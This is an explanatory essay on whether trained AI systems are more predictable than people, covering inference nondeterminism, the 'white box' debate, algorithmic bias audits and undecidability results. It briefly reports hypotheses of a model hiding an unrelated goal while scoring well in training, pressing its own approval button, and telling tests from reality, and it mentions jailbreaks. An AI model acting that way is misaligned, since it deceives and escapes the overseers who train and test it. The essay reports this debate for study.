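# Are engineered AI systems more predictable than people, and what can interpretability add?

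## What it means to predict an AI system or a person

Predictability is how well a given observer, with given information, can say in advance what a person, machine or piece of software will do. It depends on the observer as well as the system. For example, a mechanic who has listened to a car's engine can foresee a breakdown that surprises the driver. An old argument holds that machines should be easier to predict than people because engineers design them and can open them up. Testing that argument on modern artificial intelligence requires care with the word "predict", which people use for tasks of very different difficulty.

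### What there is to predict

The easiest thing to predict is usually an average, which is called aggregate prediction. A hospital can estimate what share of its patients will miss their appointments next month without knowing which ones will, and a company can estimate from a few thousand test questions how often its chatbot will answer correctly. Case-level prediction means saying whether a particular patient will turn up, or whether the chatbot will get a particular question right. An accurate average is little help with that.

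Predicting the exact action is harder still. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words chosen from a fixed list. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from one run to the next, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of just 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that a forecaster can ignore, but there are still far too many sensible ones to guess the right one.

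Most people who rely on an AI system don't need to predict everything it does. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, January 2026) separates a system's behaviour from its "validity", meaning whether the outcome is good by some stated measure. A passenger in a self-driving car can't foresee every touch of the brakes and has no reason to try, but does want to know whether the car will arrive safely. Some uncertainty about that is irreducible, or "aleatoric", because another driver may swerve. The rest is "epistemic", meaning that it comes from the forecaster's ignorance, and more data or a better method could reduce it.

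A forecaster can also try to predict behavior out of distribution, meaning in conditions that differ from those in which a system was trained or tested. For example, ten years of calm office work are weak evidence about whether someone will stay calm in a fire. The forecaster can still predict an average, a single case or an exact action, but has little relevant past behavior to base the prediction on.

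### Six cars with the same average

Zhou and colleagues use six imaginary AI systems, A to F, each driving a car, to show that systems with the same average success rate can differ in how predictable they are on each journey. All six succeed 62.5% of the time, but they fail under different conditions. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is and Car B's on fog, so a forecaster needs only one fact about each journey to predict either car. Success for Cars C and D depends on both, and a forecaster who combines the two facts can still model them quite well. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in road shape or fog, and predicting them would take a much more elaborate model, if there is a pattern at all.

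The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows only the average success rate gives every journey a 62.5% chance. The gap is 0.375 on the journeys that succeed and 0.625 on those that fail, so the score for each of the six cars is 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or about 0.23. A forecaster who also looks at a road map can score far better on car A, but the map doesn't help with car E, where the score stays near 0.23.

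Predictability depends on whether failures correlate with something the observer can check beforehand, and the average only shows how often they happen. The owner of car A can keep it off mountain roads and lose few good journeys, while the owner of car E must either accept failure on 37.5% of trips or stop using the car.

Zhou and colleagues build this into their formal definition of a system's unpredictability, which is the lowest expected error that any predictor in a permitted family can reach. A budget limits the family, for instance by capping the number of facts a predictor may use. With a budget of one fact, only cars A and B are predictable, but with two facts all four cars are. Calling a system unpredictable therefore always means that it is unpredictable by a particular family of predictors.

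The cars are invented, but Zhou and colleagues also report the same pattern in real data from a competition in which AI agents navigated simulated arenas to reach rewards. Forecasts based on the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate improved the score to 0.176, and adding the reward's size, distance and position improved it to 0.154. One agent, Sparklemotion, succeeded more often than another, Juohmaru, but was much harder to predict.

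A system can even be useless and perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that routes customer complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one: its accuracy is zero, and anybody who knows its habit can forecast every result. A router that picks at random is right one time in five. Nobody can name its next choice more often than that, yet a forecaster who always bets on failure will be right four times in five. (The paper puts this router's predictability at 0.20. That figure fits guesses about which department it will choose. The paper's own definition concerns guesses about whether the choice will be correct, and for those the figure should be 0.80.)

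### Who predicts, and what they can see

Predictions about an AI system can come from a person, from the system itself through the confidence it attaches to its answers, or from a separate statistical model trained on records of past successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues discuss all three and mostly favour the separate model, partly because a system usually has to run on a case before it can give a confidence estimate for it.

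People's sense that they can predict a machine is also an imperfect guide to whether they can. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people work with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. They varied how random the program was and whether it explained its outputs. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was, but not how accurately they predicted it. Extra randomness made their predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. Even so, people who felt the program was more predictable also predicted it better, while those who trusted it more predicted it worse. The study tested only one simple classifier, and an engineer who works with a system every day may judge it better. Still, the results are a good reason to check how often someone's predictions are correct before believing that they know what a machine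 will do.

Observers also differ in what they can see. An observer with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also read and change its internals. People are mostly black boxes to one another. AI companies have white-box access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model whose maker has published its internals.

Access, understanding and prediction are different things that are easily confused. A person who owns a book in a language they cannot read has access to every page without understanding it. Meteorologists understand thunderstorms fairly well but cannot predict where the next bolt of lightning will strike. A passenger who checks the weather before getting into car B can predict what the car will do without understanding anything about how it drives.

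### Written programs and trained networks

An observer with white-box access finds different things inside a system depending on how it was made. In a hand-written program, programmers write the rules themselves, such as a rule that sends refund requests more than thirty days old to a manager. Another programmer can read each rule and ask why it was included.

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules. Developers arrange small computing units, called neurons, in connected layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce a single number, its activation. The weights start out random, and training sets them. For a language model, the training software feeds in text, compares the model's forecast of the next token with the token that really follows, and shifts the weights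 very slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of answers. Large models have billions of weights or more, and no engineer chose any of them individually.

Hydari and Iqbal give a small example of a customer-service model that has just processed the words "refund order please". Its final activations are two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. Each possible next step has its own pair of weights. The weights for "look up the order" are 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. A standard formula turns these four scores into probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, respectively. A different message would produce different activations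 and therefore different scores, but the weights change only when the model is retrained.

Every step of that calculation is visible, and anyone with a real model's weights can follow its arithmetic just as exactly. But a real model has thousands of unlabelled activations at every step. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. Its mechanistic branch tries to work out the actual computation part by part, somewhat like an engineer reconstructing the source code of a finished program. Interpretability researchers use their access to a model's internals to try to understand it, but whether that understanding improves prediction is a separate question.

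### Determinism and the repeated prompt

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's arithmetic is deterministic under controlled conditions, and chance normally enters only at the last step, when the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities the model has computed. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the most probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable one. A model at temperature zero should therefore answer the same question in the same words every time.

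In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment on whether a language model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. They sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then began to diverge. These figures come from Nowrin's seminar slides, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which share the original post's title.

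Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, adds 1230, 23.4 and 23.4 in a low-precision format and gets 1276 when starting with 1230, but 1277 when adding the two small numbers first. The order changes in practice because a server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size varies with traffic, and its low-level routines add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. Other users' requests therefore alter the last digits of the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. This usually doesn't affect the output, but occasionally two tokens are almost tied and the tiny change puts a different one on top, so the model continues from a different text.

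Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how far one such flip spreads. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again under mixed traffic. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, though, most pairs rarely had the same token at the same position.

He and colleagues repaired the fault by rewriting the routines so that they add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The repair slows the server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss at about 61.5% of throughput in the first version and about 34% after other engineers improved it. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a single request that needed exact repeatability, in a batch of eleven, cut the output of the whole batch from 931 tokens a second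 to 415. In January 2026 they remarked that operators largely reserved deterministic modes for debugging and verification. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests that run entirely alone. Their answers can still differ because the server sometimes reuses stored work from an earlier prompt and sometimes recomputes it. *Vosti* (2026) concludes that the whole serving system has to be deterministic, including its scheduler and memory.

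For AI agents, which use a language model to take actions such as querying a database or issuing a refund, a changed token can matter a good deal. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, the output for looking up an order differs by a few tokens from the output for escalating a dispute. Agents also deal with web pages and databases that change between runs, and fixing the arithmetic won't prevent those changes.

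Even if all of it did stay fixed, a forecaster would still have to predict the first run, and determinism guarantees only that later runs will match it. The repaired Qwen3 model repeats its answer about Feynman exactly, but somebody had to run it once to learn that answer. Nobody can write down the 1,000 tokens it would produce about a different physicist without first running the model, or a copy of it, on that exact prompt. The unrepaired model was also quite predictable in some respects, since anyone who had seen one of its answers could have given the first 102 tokens of the other 999.

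Exact repetition is still useful for investigating failures. If investigators kept the full record, they can replay the failure, change one thing at a time and see what made the difference. They can't do this with a person, because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind.

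## The argument that designed systems can be inspected and constrained more fully than minds

Replaying a failure is only one of the things that engineers can do with a machine and not with a person. The old argument that machines should be easier to predict rests on a list of them. For modern AI systems it has five premises:

1. Engineers can read every weight in the system and every activation it computes.
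2. They can copy the system, reset it to an earlier state and run it again.
3. They can control its inputs, down to the last word.
4. They can edit its internals directly.
5. They can limit its permissions, such as which files it can open and whether it can spend money.

People can't be inspected or constrained to anything like the same degree. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at the research group EleutherAI, notes in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that brain scanners pick up only coarse signals such as blood flow, and that electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. An employer can take away an employee's keys, but can't choose everything the employee reads or test ten ways of asking for a favour on ten identical copies of the employee.

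Defenders of the argument conclude that AI systems should be easier to predict and control than people. But the premises only list things that engineers can do. The conclusion about prediction also requires that someone who can do these things can work out beforehand how the system will behave. Most defenders have a slightly different goal, such as safer training or a way to prove discrimination in court, and they don't always supply this extra premise.

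### Training without understanding

Belrose called her version "the white box argument". Later in 2023, she and another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, developed it in the essay *AI is easy to control*, where they call neural networks white boxes and brains black boxes.

Belrose and Pope think the most important use of this access is gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the direction of each change by calculating, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would help or hurt the network's performance on a chosen measure, and by how much.

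The customer-service model described earlier shows how little a developer needs to understand to do this. Its activations were 1.0 and 0.5, and its weights for looking up the order were 2.0 and 1.0, which gave a score of 2.5. The most efficient way to raise that score is to increase each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Adding a tenth of each activation makes the weights 2.1 and 1.05, and the score becomes 2.1 × 1.0 + 1.05 × 0.5 = 2.625. The model is now more likely to look up the order, and the developer never had to ask what the two activations stood for. (Real training works from errors in the final probabilities and adjusts weights throughout the network, but the principle is the same.)

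Parents cannot directly modify a child's brain, so they set an example, reward and punish. Belrose points out that children sometimes do the exact opposite of what they are told. She argues that if people could observe and modify everything in a child's brain, they could calculate the changes that would produce the behaviour they wanted.

The same small edit affects the model's response to other messages. Suppose another message produces activations of 3.0 and −1.0. The edit raises its score for looking up the order from 5.0 to 5.25. Anyone can work out such side effects on paper when there are only two weights, but with billions of weights developers mostly have to find them by testing.

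Belrose also makes a bolder claim, that gradient descent would almost surely remove a secret plan to kill people, because the machinery for such a plan does nothing to earn better ratings and training tends to favour the simplest network that performs well. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, replies that a system with an unrelated goal might understand that it needs high scores for now, and earn them. Training would then improve its ability to score well and leave the goal alone. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, adds that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. In a comment under Byrnes's essay, Belrose asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire. These arguments all rely on how training and brains work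 in general, and settling the matter would take tests on networks that actually have hidden goals.

### Biased programs and biased people

The best-developed example of the argument concerns a much simpler kind of program. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares two studies of racial bias that Mullainathan helped carry out, one of hiring managers and one of a computer program.

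For the first, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and gave a random half of them distinctively black names. Résumés with white names got 50% more interview calls. The researchers spent months collecting advertisements every day, faxing résumés and setting up phone numbers with voicemail before they had any data to analyse. Even then, they could show only an average bias, not that any one firm was at fault.

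The second study examined a program that helps decide which patients get extra care and has affected roughly 100 million people in the United States. Mullainathan and his colleagues in effect queried it hundreds of thousands of times about individual patients. It rated black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients because its makers had measured sickness by health spending, and American society spends less on black patients than on white patients who are just as ill. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who got extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would fix the fault. Changing the hiring managers was much harder, and Mullainathan notes that training against implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

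Mullainathan's team found the fault by running the program on many cases, and could explain it because people had chosen what the program should predict. Neither step required reading the program's internals. The program also had the narrow job of turning a patient's records into a risk score. Nobody can go through a chatbot's possible inputs in the same way.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to discrimination law. It distinguishes two algorithms that people often treat as one. A "trainer" takes past data and an objective, such as finding the salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, and produces a "screener", which scores each new applicant. A court can ask which data the trainer used and which objective its designers chose. It can also change one fact about an applicant and see whether the screener's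 decision changes. A manager can't reliably answer the equivalent questions, because people sometimes lie about their reasons or don't know them.

In the same paper, Kleinberg and colleagues write that "to know what an algorithm will do, one must run it", and they call predicting it just by reading it a mathematical impossibility. That is true of programs in general, though many individual programs are simple enough to predict by reading them. They also warn that the advantages over human decisions depend on rules that make companies keep their training data and other records and open them to examination. Without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the United States didn't have them. An applicant rejected by a secret program can't use any of the argument's five premises.

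With good records, though, outsiders can study people's decisions in much the same way as a program's. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method for finding "unjustified" disparities, such as hiring that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether a manager or an algorithm made the decisions. For average bias, then, the gap in how well people and machines can be inspected may be smaller than the contrast between faxed résumés and a few hundred thousand queries suggests.

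### Understanding a system through its purpose

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error, because critics are looking at the machinery when they should be looking at the people who chose to use it. Those people had a purpose and some reason to think the system was good enough for it. According to Kroll, one can always understand a system through its design, including what it is for and which alternatives its designers rejected, and through measurements of its inputs, outputs and effects.

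Kroll gives the example of a lending model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Good clothes may well correlate with income, but wearing them doesn't make someone creditworthy. A reviewer can reject the model for that reason without tracing its calculations. When outsiders can't understand a system, Kroll mostly blames the power of the people who run it, who could explain their choices but don't.

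Kroll concedes that systems that learn from data are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, that audits can't guarantee to uncover how a system works, and that there are mathematical limits to the analysis of software. But Kroll argues that a company that uses such a system without adequate testing has made a choice, and calls that choice malpractice. Kroll also considers it malpractice to fail to make a system reproducible when it ought to be. The repaired Qwen3 server described earlier supports the claim that engineers can achieve reproducibility, although the repair made the server slower.

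I find Kroll's account most convincing for systems with one job.

A reviewer who knows the purpose of a lending model can work out what its outputs should look like and what would count as a mistake. A general-purpose chatbot is meant to help with almost anything, so its purpose is little help in predicting what it will write next. In addition, Kroll is mainly concerned with accountability, and a company can be accountable for a system that nobody can predict.

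In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky treat transparency and predictability as goals that designers have to work for. They argue that algorithms that take over social functions, such as approving mortgages, should be transparent to inspection and predictable to the people they govern. They also note that a neural network is much harder to inspect than a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions.

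### Having the weights and understanding them

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts that having a network's weights is a reason for hope. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Soares objects that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what is going on inside the network, and that interpretability research is closing it slowly. Soares also worries that researchers who begin to understand networks will probably see how to make them more capable before they see how to make them safe, and that somebody will use the first discovery without waiting for the second.

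Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the argument. Pope wrote that the white box claim was entirely about training and had almost nothing to do with interpretability, and that training works even if the person doing it has no idea how the network functions. Pope also expects human values to be easy for a network to learn, so that developers would have a well-meaning system before one powerful enough to destroy civilisation.

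Pope's reply may save the claim about control, but it gives up the most obvious way to use access to a network to predict its behavior, which is to understand how the network works. Without that understanding, developers know only how the network performed in training and testing, and they have to guess how far that performance will carry over to new conditions.

Byrnes and Belrose had argued about the phrase "white box" a couple of months earlier. Belrose had written that people can analyse and manipulate networks however they want "at essentially no cost". Byrnes replied that anyone can take a suitcase of money out of a dumpster at essentially no cost, provided they know it is there. Byrnes then asked how an ordinary software engineer would describe a one-terabyte compiled program. Compiling translates source code into machine instructions and usually discards the programmers' comments.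 An engineer could read every bit of the file and step through the program as it ran, but Byrnes predicted that most would still call it closer to a black box.

Belrose replied that the compiled program was a white box in a minimal sense, but that reshaping it would take a lot of work. A developer can simply train a network with a trillion weights to do something else. This works because networks are differentiable, which means that software can calculate the small effect a tiny change to a weight has on the output. Changing one bit of a compiled program, by contrast, may do nothing or crash it.

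Byrnes thought that being able to control a system and being able to understand it were separate properties. A black box can have plenty of knobs that change what it does. An old thermostat with a broken dial has no working knobs, but its mechanism is easy to understand. A metal strip bends as it warms and trips a switch at a fixed temperature. Turning a black box's knobs teaches people only about the settings they try, while understanding the thermostat's mechanism lets them predict what it will do at temperatures nobody has tested.

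In December, Byrnes tried to get past the argument over words by proposing two facts that both sides could accept. First, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Second, if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, designers can usually find out much sooner why an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air. Kaj Sotala, commenting under Byrnes's essay, expected good tools for such questions about models in less than a decade.

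Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar contrast in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, also contained many numbers and produced many more as it ran. Its engineers could have said exactly what each one meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the program's play. Yudkowsky and Soares say modern networks are understood less than a thousandth as well. They acknowledge that they didn't calculate this figure, so it is best read as a strong opinion.

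They also describe how researchers at the laboratory Transluce corrected an error in a small Llama model, which had answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the unusually strong activations were linked to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a list of dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but remarked that fixing the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

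Deep Blue also shows that understanding a system isn't always enough to predict its exact actions. Its engineers knew what every number meant, but they couldn't have named its next move in a difficult position without running it or doing the same calculation themselves. Otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov without the computer. They could still be confident that the move would be legal and probably strong.

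The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that anyone will ever understand neural networks as well as IBM's engineers understood Deep Blue. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Ball compares them to markets and living things, which have an order that nobody designed. Training searches a vast range of possible networks for one that works, without favouring those that people can understand. Ball points out that researchers can measure everything inside a network perfectly and still fail to explain it. Ball expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", but never perfectly predictable, because Ball considers intelligent things inherently unpredictable. This reason is more an assertion than an argument, since a system can be intelligent and still behave predictably in most of the ways its users care about.

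If Ball is right, less of an AI system is designed than the old argument assumes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, people design the trainer, and the trainer produces the screener. Some companies hope to design the trained model as well. Goodfire's *intentional design* is a plan to use interpretability tools during training to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. If it works, developers would know more about why a model behaves as it does.

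### Resets, inputs and experiments

Developers can reset and rerun a system without understanding it, so most of the objections above don't undermine this part of the argument. Pope and Belrose stress that developers can run many experiments on an AI system and wipe its memory after each one, so it can't adapt to them. Psychologists can't do that with their subjects. Belrose later added that even developers who could only write prompts, without access to the weights, would be better placed than people dealing with other people, because they could run so many controlled experiments.

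Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment under Byrnes's essay that developers have white-box access to a network, more control over its training environment, inputs and rewards than anyone has over a person's, and a better chance of finding out which methods work. Marks was less sure that these advantages would be enough for systems that are much smarter than people and operate in the real world, where developers would struggle to monitor many of their interactions.

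In one of Marks's examples, a model knows that people rate it by pressing a thumbs-up button. Throughout training, people press the button exactly when they are happy with an answer, so the training record can't show which of the two the model might have come to pursue, happy people or pressed buttons. One can happen without the other only in a new situation, for example if the model finds a way to press the button itself. Rerunning the old cases wouldn't help a forecaster predict what the model would do then.

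Developers could build a test in which the button and the person's happiness no longer go together, but they would have to think of it first. The system would also have to behave in the test as it would in reality. Samin and Soares both doubt that people could fool a very capable system into mistaking a simulation for the real world.

Byrnes raised a different problem with systems that keep learning while they work. Reading the morning newspaper changes such a system's weights, so earlier experiments were on a slightly different system. Belrose answered that developers can let the system learn for a while in various environments as part of the experiment and watch what happens. That seems a reasonable answer for short periods, but after a year of work in a place that nobody simulated, the system would have a history that no experiment had covered, much as a person does.

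The two also disagreed about how much it helps to control a system's inputs. Byrnes wrote that a person can lie in bed, stare into space and have an important idea about string theory, and that a future AI system might do the same with no new input. Belrose replied that developers can cut a system's reasoning short, make it explain itself in words or roll it back to an earlier state, and found it baffling that anyone would think these controls mostly didn't matter.

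Developers also lose control over inputs when a company releases a model, because users then choose the prompts. Some users write "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce things its developers tried to prevent. Pope and Belrose regard jailbreaks as another way to control an AI system. Marks objected that the developers wanted a model that would never write racist text, whatever anyone typed, and had failed to make one. Both descriptions are fair, because the user who wrote the jailbreak may know very well what the model will do next, while the developer, who hasn't seen the prompt, doesn't.

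### Whether machines should have to explain more than people do

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. They review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, and conclude that AI does only slightly worse in some respects and better in others. A judge or a doctor can give reasons, but nobody can inspect the processes that produce their intuitions and hunches.

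*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends a double standard of transparency. It describes two kinds of situation in which algorithms should have to be more transparent than people, but doesn't claim that they always should.

One reason to demand more of machines is the kind of mistakes they make. *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, by Patil and Heinrichs, discusses an image-recognition network that mistook a stop sign with a few small black and white rectangles on it for a 45 speed-limit sign, an error no child who knew road signs would make. Patil and Heinrichs accept that AI errors are often rare, but the people who depend on a system can't tell when to expect one. They have at least some idea of when human drivers will make mistakes, from long experience of other people and of themselves.

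Giving reasons can also make people more predictable, even when they don't know their own minds very well. If a manager tells colleagues that she promotes people for reliability, they can hold her to it, and she may start to make decisions that fit what she said. A program that produces an explanation after each decision won't necessarily change its later decisions to match. This weakens the case for treating the two kinds of explanation alike, because a person's explanation is partly a commitment about future behaviour.

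Patil and Heinrichs think that explanations may never be good enough for very complex systems, and suggest a check that doesn't need them. A network that predicts a disease from a brain scan could also predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor already knows. If it gets those wrong, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis before acting on it. They admit that it is hard to say which extra predictions would be informative for a given disease. A badly chosen one would be useless, and might even make the diagnosis less accurate.

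### Which premises help with prediction

Developers can read a network's weights and edit them. Editing gives them a good deal of control, since they can train the network towards whatever they can measure. But neither this access nor this control lets an observer predict what the network will do in a case nobody has tried.

None of the five premises provides understanding on its own, but several make it easier to gain. Transluce's researchers read the activations, formed a guess about dates and Bible verses, and checked it by suppressing those activations and asking the model again. Neuroscientists can rarely run such a clean test on a person. Only research results, not the premises, can show how much of a network anyone has explained this way.

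Copying and rerunning a system lets people predict its behavior without understanding it. A company can try a customer's message on a copy of its agent before the real agent sees it. It can also run many trials to estimate how often the agent fails. If 1,000 independent trials on typical cases produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, because a system that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. A person tested repeatedly would remember earlier trials and might behave differently in later ones. But the estimate holds only for cases like those in the trials, and Marks's example of the thumbs-up button shows how a new case can differ in the one way that matters.

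A system is easier to test if its operator still controls the inputs after release. If a program accepts only a form with four questions and ten possible answers to each, it can receive just 10,000 different inputs, and the operator can test them all. A chatbot with an open text box can receive far too many different inputs to test every one.

Limits on permissions allow a more modest prediction, about what a system won't do. An agent with no access to the payment system can't issue a refund, whatever its weights contain and whatever a user types. Kroll describes how engineers of safety-critical systems start from "invariants", properties that must always hold, such as a plane's control surface always responding to the pilot. A permission limit works similarly if the ordinary software that enforces it has no faults. It doesn't determine what the agent will do with the permissions it has,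 and a useful agent needs quite a few.

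## What theory says about predicting programs and agents

Designers limit a machine's permissions by deciding what it may do. In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace made a broader claim about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But the person giving the orders may not know what the result will be. Lovelace also pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as somebody knew the steps.

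The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered a later version of the remark, which held that machines never surprise people. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," Turing wrote, mostly because his calculations of what they would do were hurried. Turing thought the claim that machines never surprise people rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still be surprised by their consequences years later.

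Turing had also written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried. Someone who could read the program could have worked out any result by hand, so its predictability depended on whether the observer had access to the program. Turing expected that the teachers of learning machines would often have little idea of what was going on inside them, but would still be able to predict their behaviour to some extent.

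### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known mathematical limit on prediction is the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. A method that could always answer this question would be extremely powerful. Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A short program could try every combination and stop only if it found a counterexample. Anyone with the method could settle the theorem just by asking whether this program ever stops.

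There is no such method. Suppose somebody had written a checker that takes any program and any input and always says correctly whether the program will stop. A programmer could use it to build a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the checker answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If the checker answers no, Contrary stops. Now give Contrary its own text. Whichever answer the checker gives about Contrary, Contrary does the opposite, so the checker is wrong. (People usually credit this proof to Turing's famous paper of the 1930s. Paulson notes that the paper treats a related property called circularity, and that Christopher Strachey reported in 1965 having heard a proof about halting from Turing.)

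Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever issue a refund. For any program and input, we could write a new program that runs the old one on that input in a sealed simulation and then issues a refund. The new program issues a refund only if the old one stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

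The theorem covers only what programs do, not how they are written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that a checker can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. A checker can also decide whether a program's text contains an instruction to issue refunds, but no checker can always tell whether the program will ever reach that instruction.

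### What the theorems leave open

*The Unverifiability* concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify the safe behaviour of a general AI system over all possible inputs. This is right about a single verifier that has to work for every possible system, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular system. For example, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s also proved that the program searching for a counterexample never stops, though it came more than 350 years after Fermat made the claim.

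The same paper's second argument does apply to particular systems. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal framework rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, including some about programs. A system could therefore be safe even if its safety can't be proved in the chosen framework. But this only shows that such systems are possible, and designers can try to build systems whose properties are easier to prove.

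In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment, meaning that its outputs fit what people want. They recommend that developers instead assemble models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and that every model stop after a finite number of steps. Much of the difficulty then lies in proving that the operations are aligned, because somebody has to define "aligned" precisely enough for a proof.

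Software engineers already have useful tools for proving that programs stop. In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko still require every answer to be correct but let the tool answer "unknown", so Contrary does not defeat it. Their earlier paper, *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, describes such a tool. It could handle pieces of code more than 20,000 lines long, and they tested it on device drivers, the programs through which a computer controls its hardware. *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011), a column by a researcher who had spent years studying the boundary between solvable and unsolvable problems, recalls that unsolvability once seemed an insurmountable obstacle.

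Running a program isn't always necessary for knowing what it will do, because termination tools prove facts about programs without running them. It isn't always enough either, since running a program for a year without seeing it stop doesn't show whether it will stop the year after. People are therefore wrong when they summarise these theorems, as they sometimes do, as saying that one has to run a program to know what it will do.

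The halting problem does not apply to questions with a time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. A typical language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and its operator can limit the number of tokens it writes, so every answer ends. In principle, somebody could test whether any prompt of 20 tokens makes the model write a particular sentence at temperature zero. But with the 50,000-token vocabulary from Hydari and Iqbal's calculation, trying every such prompt at a trillion a second would take about 3 × 10^74 years, though a cleverer method might be faster. The halting problem applies again if an agent can write and run its own programs, unless its operator also limits how long those programs can run.

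### Predicting a program by running a copy

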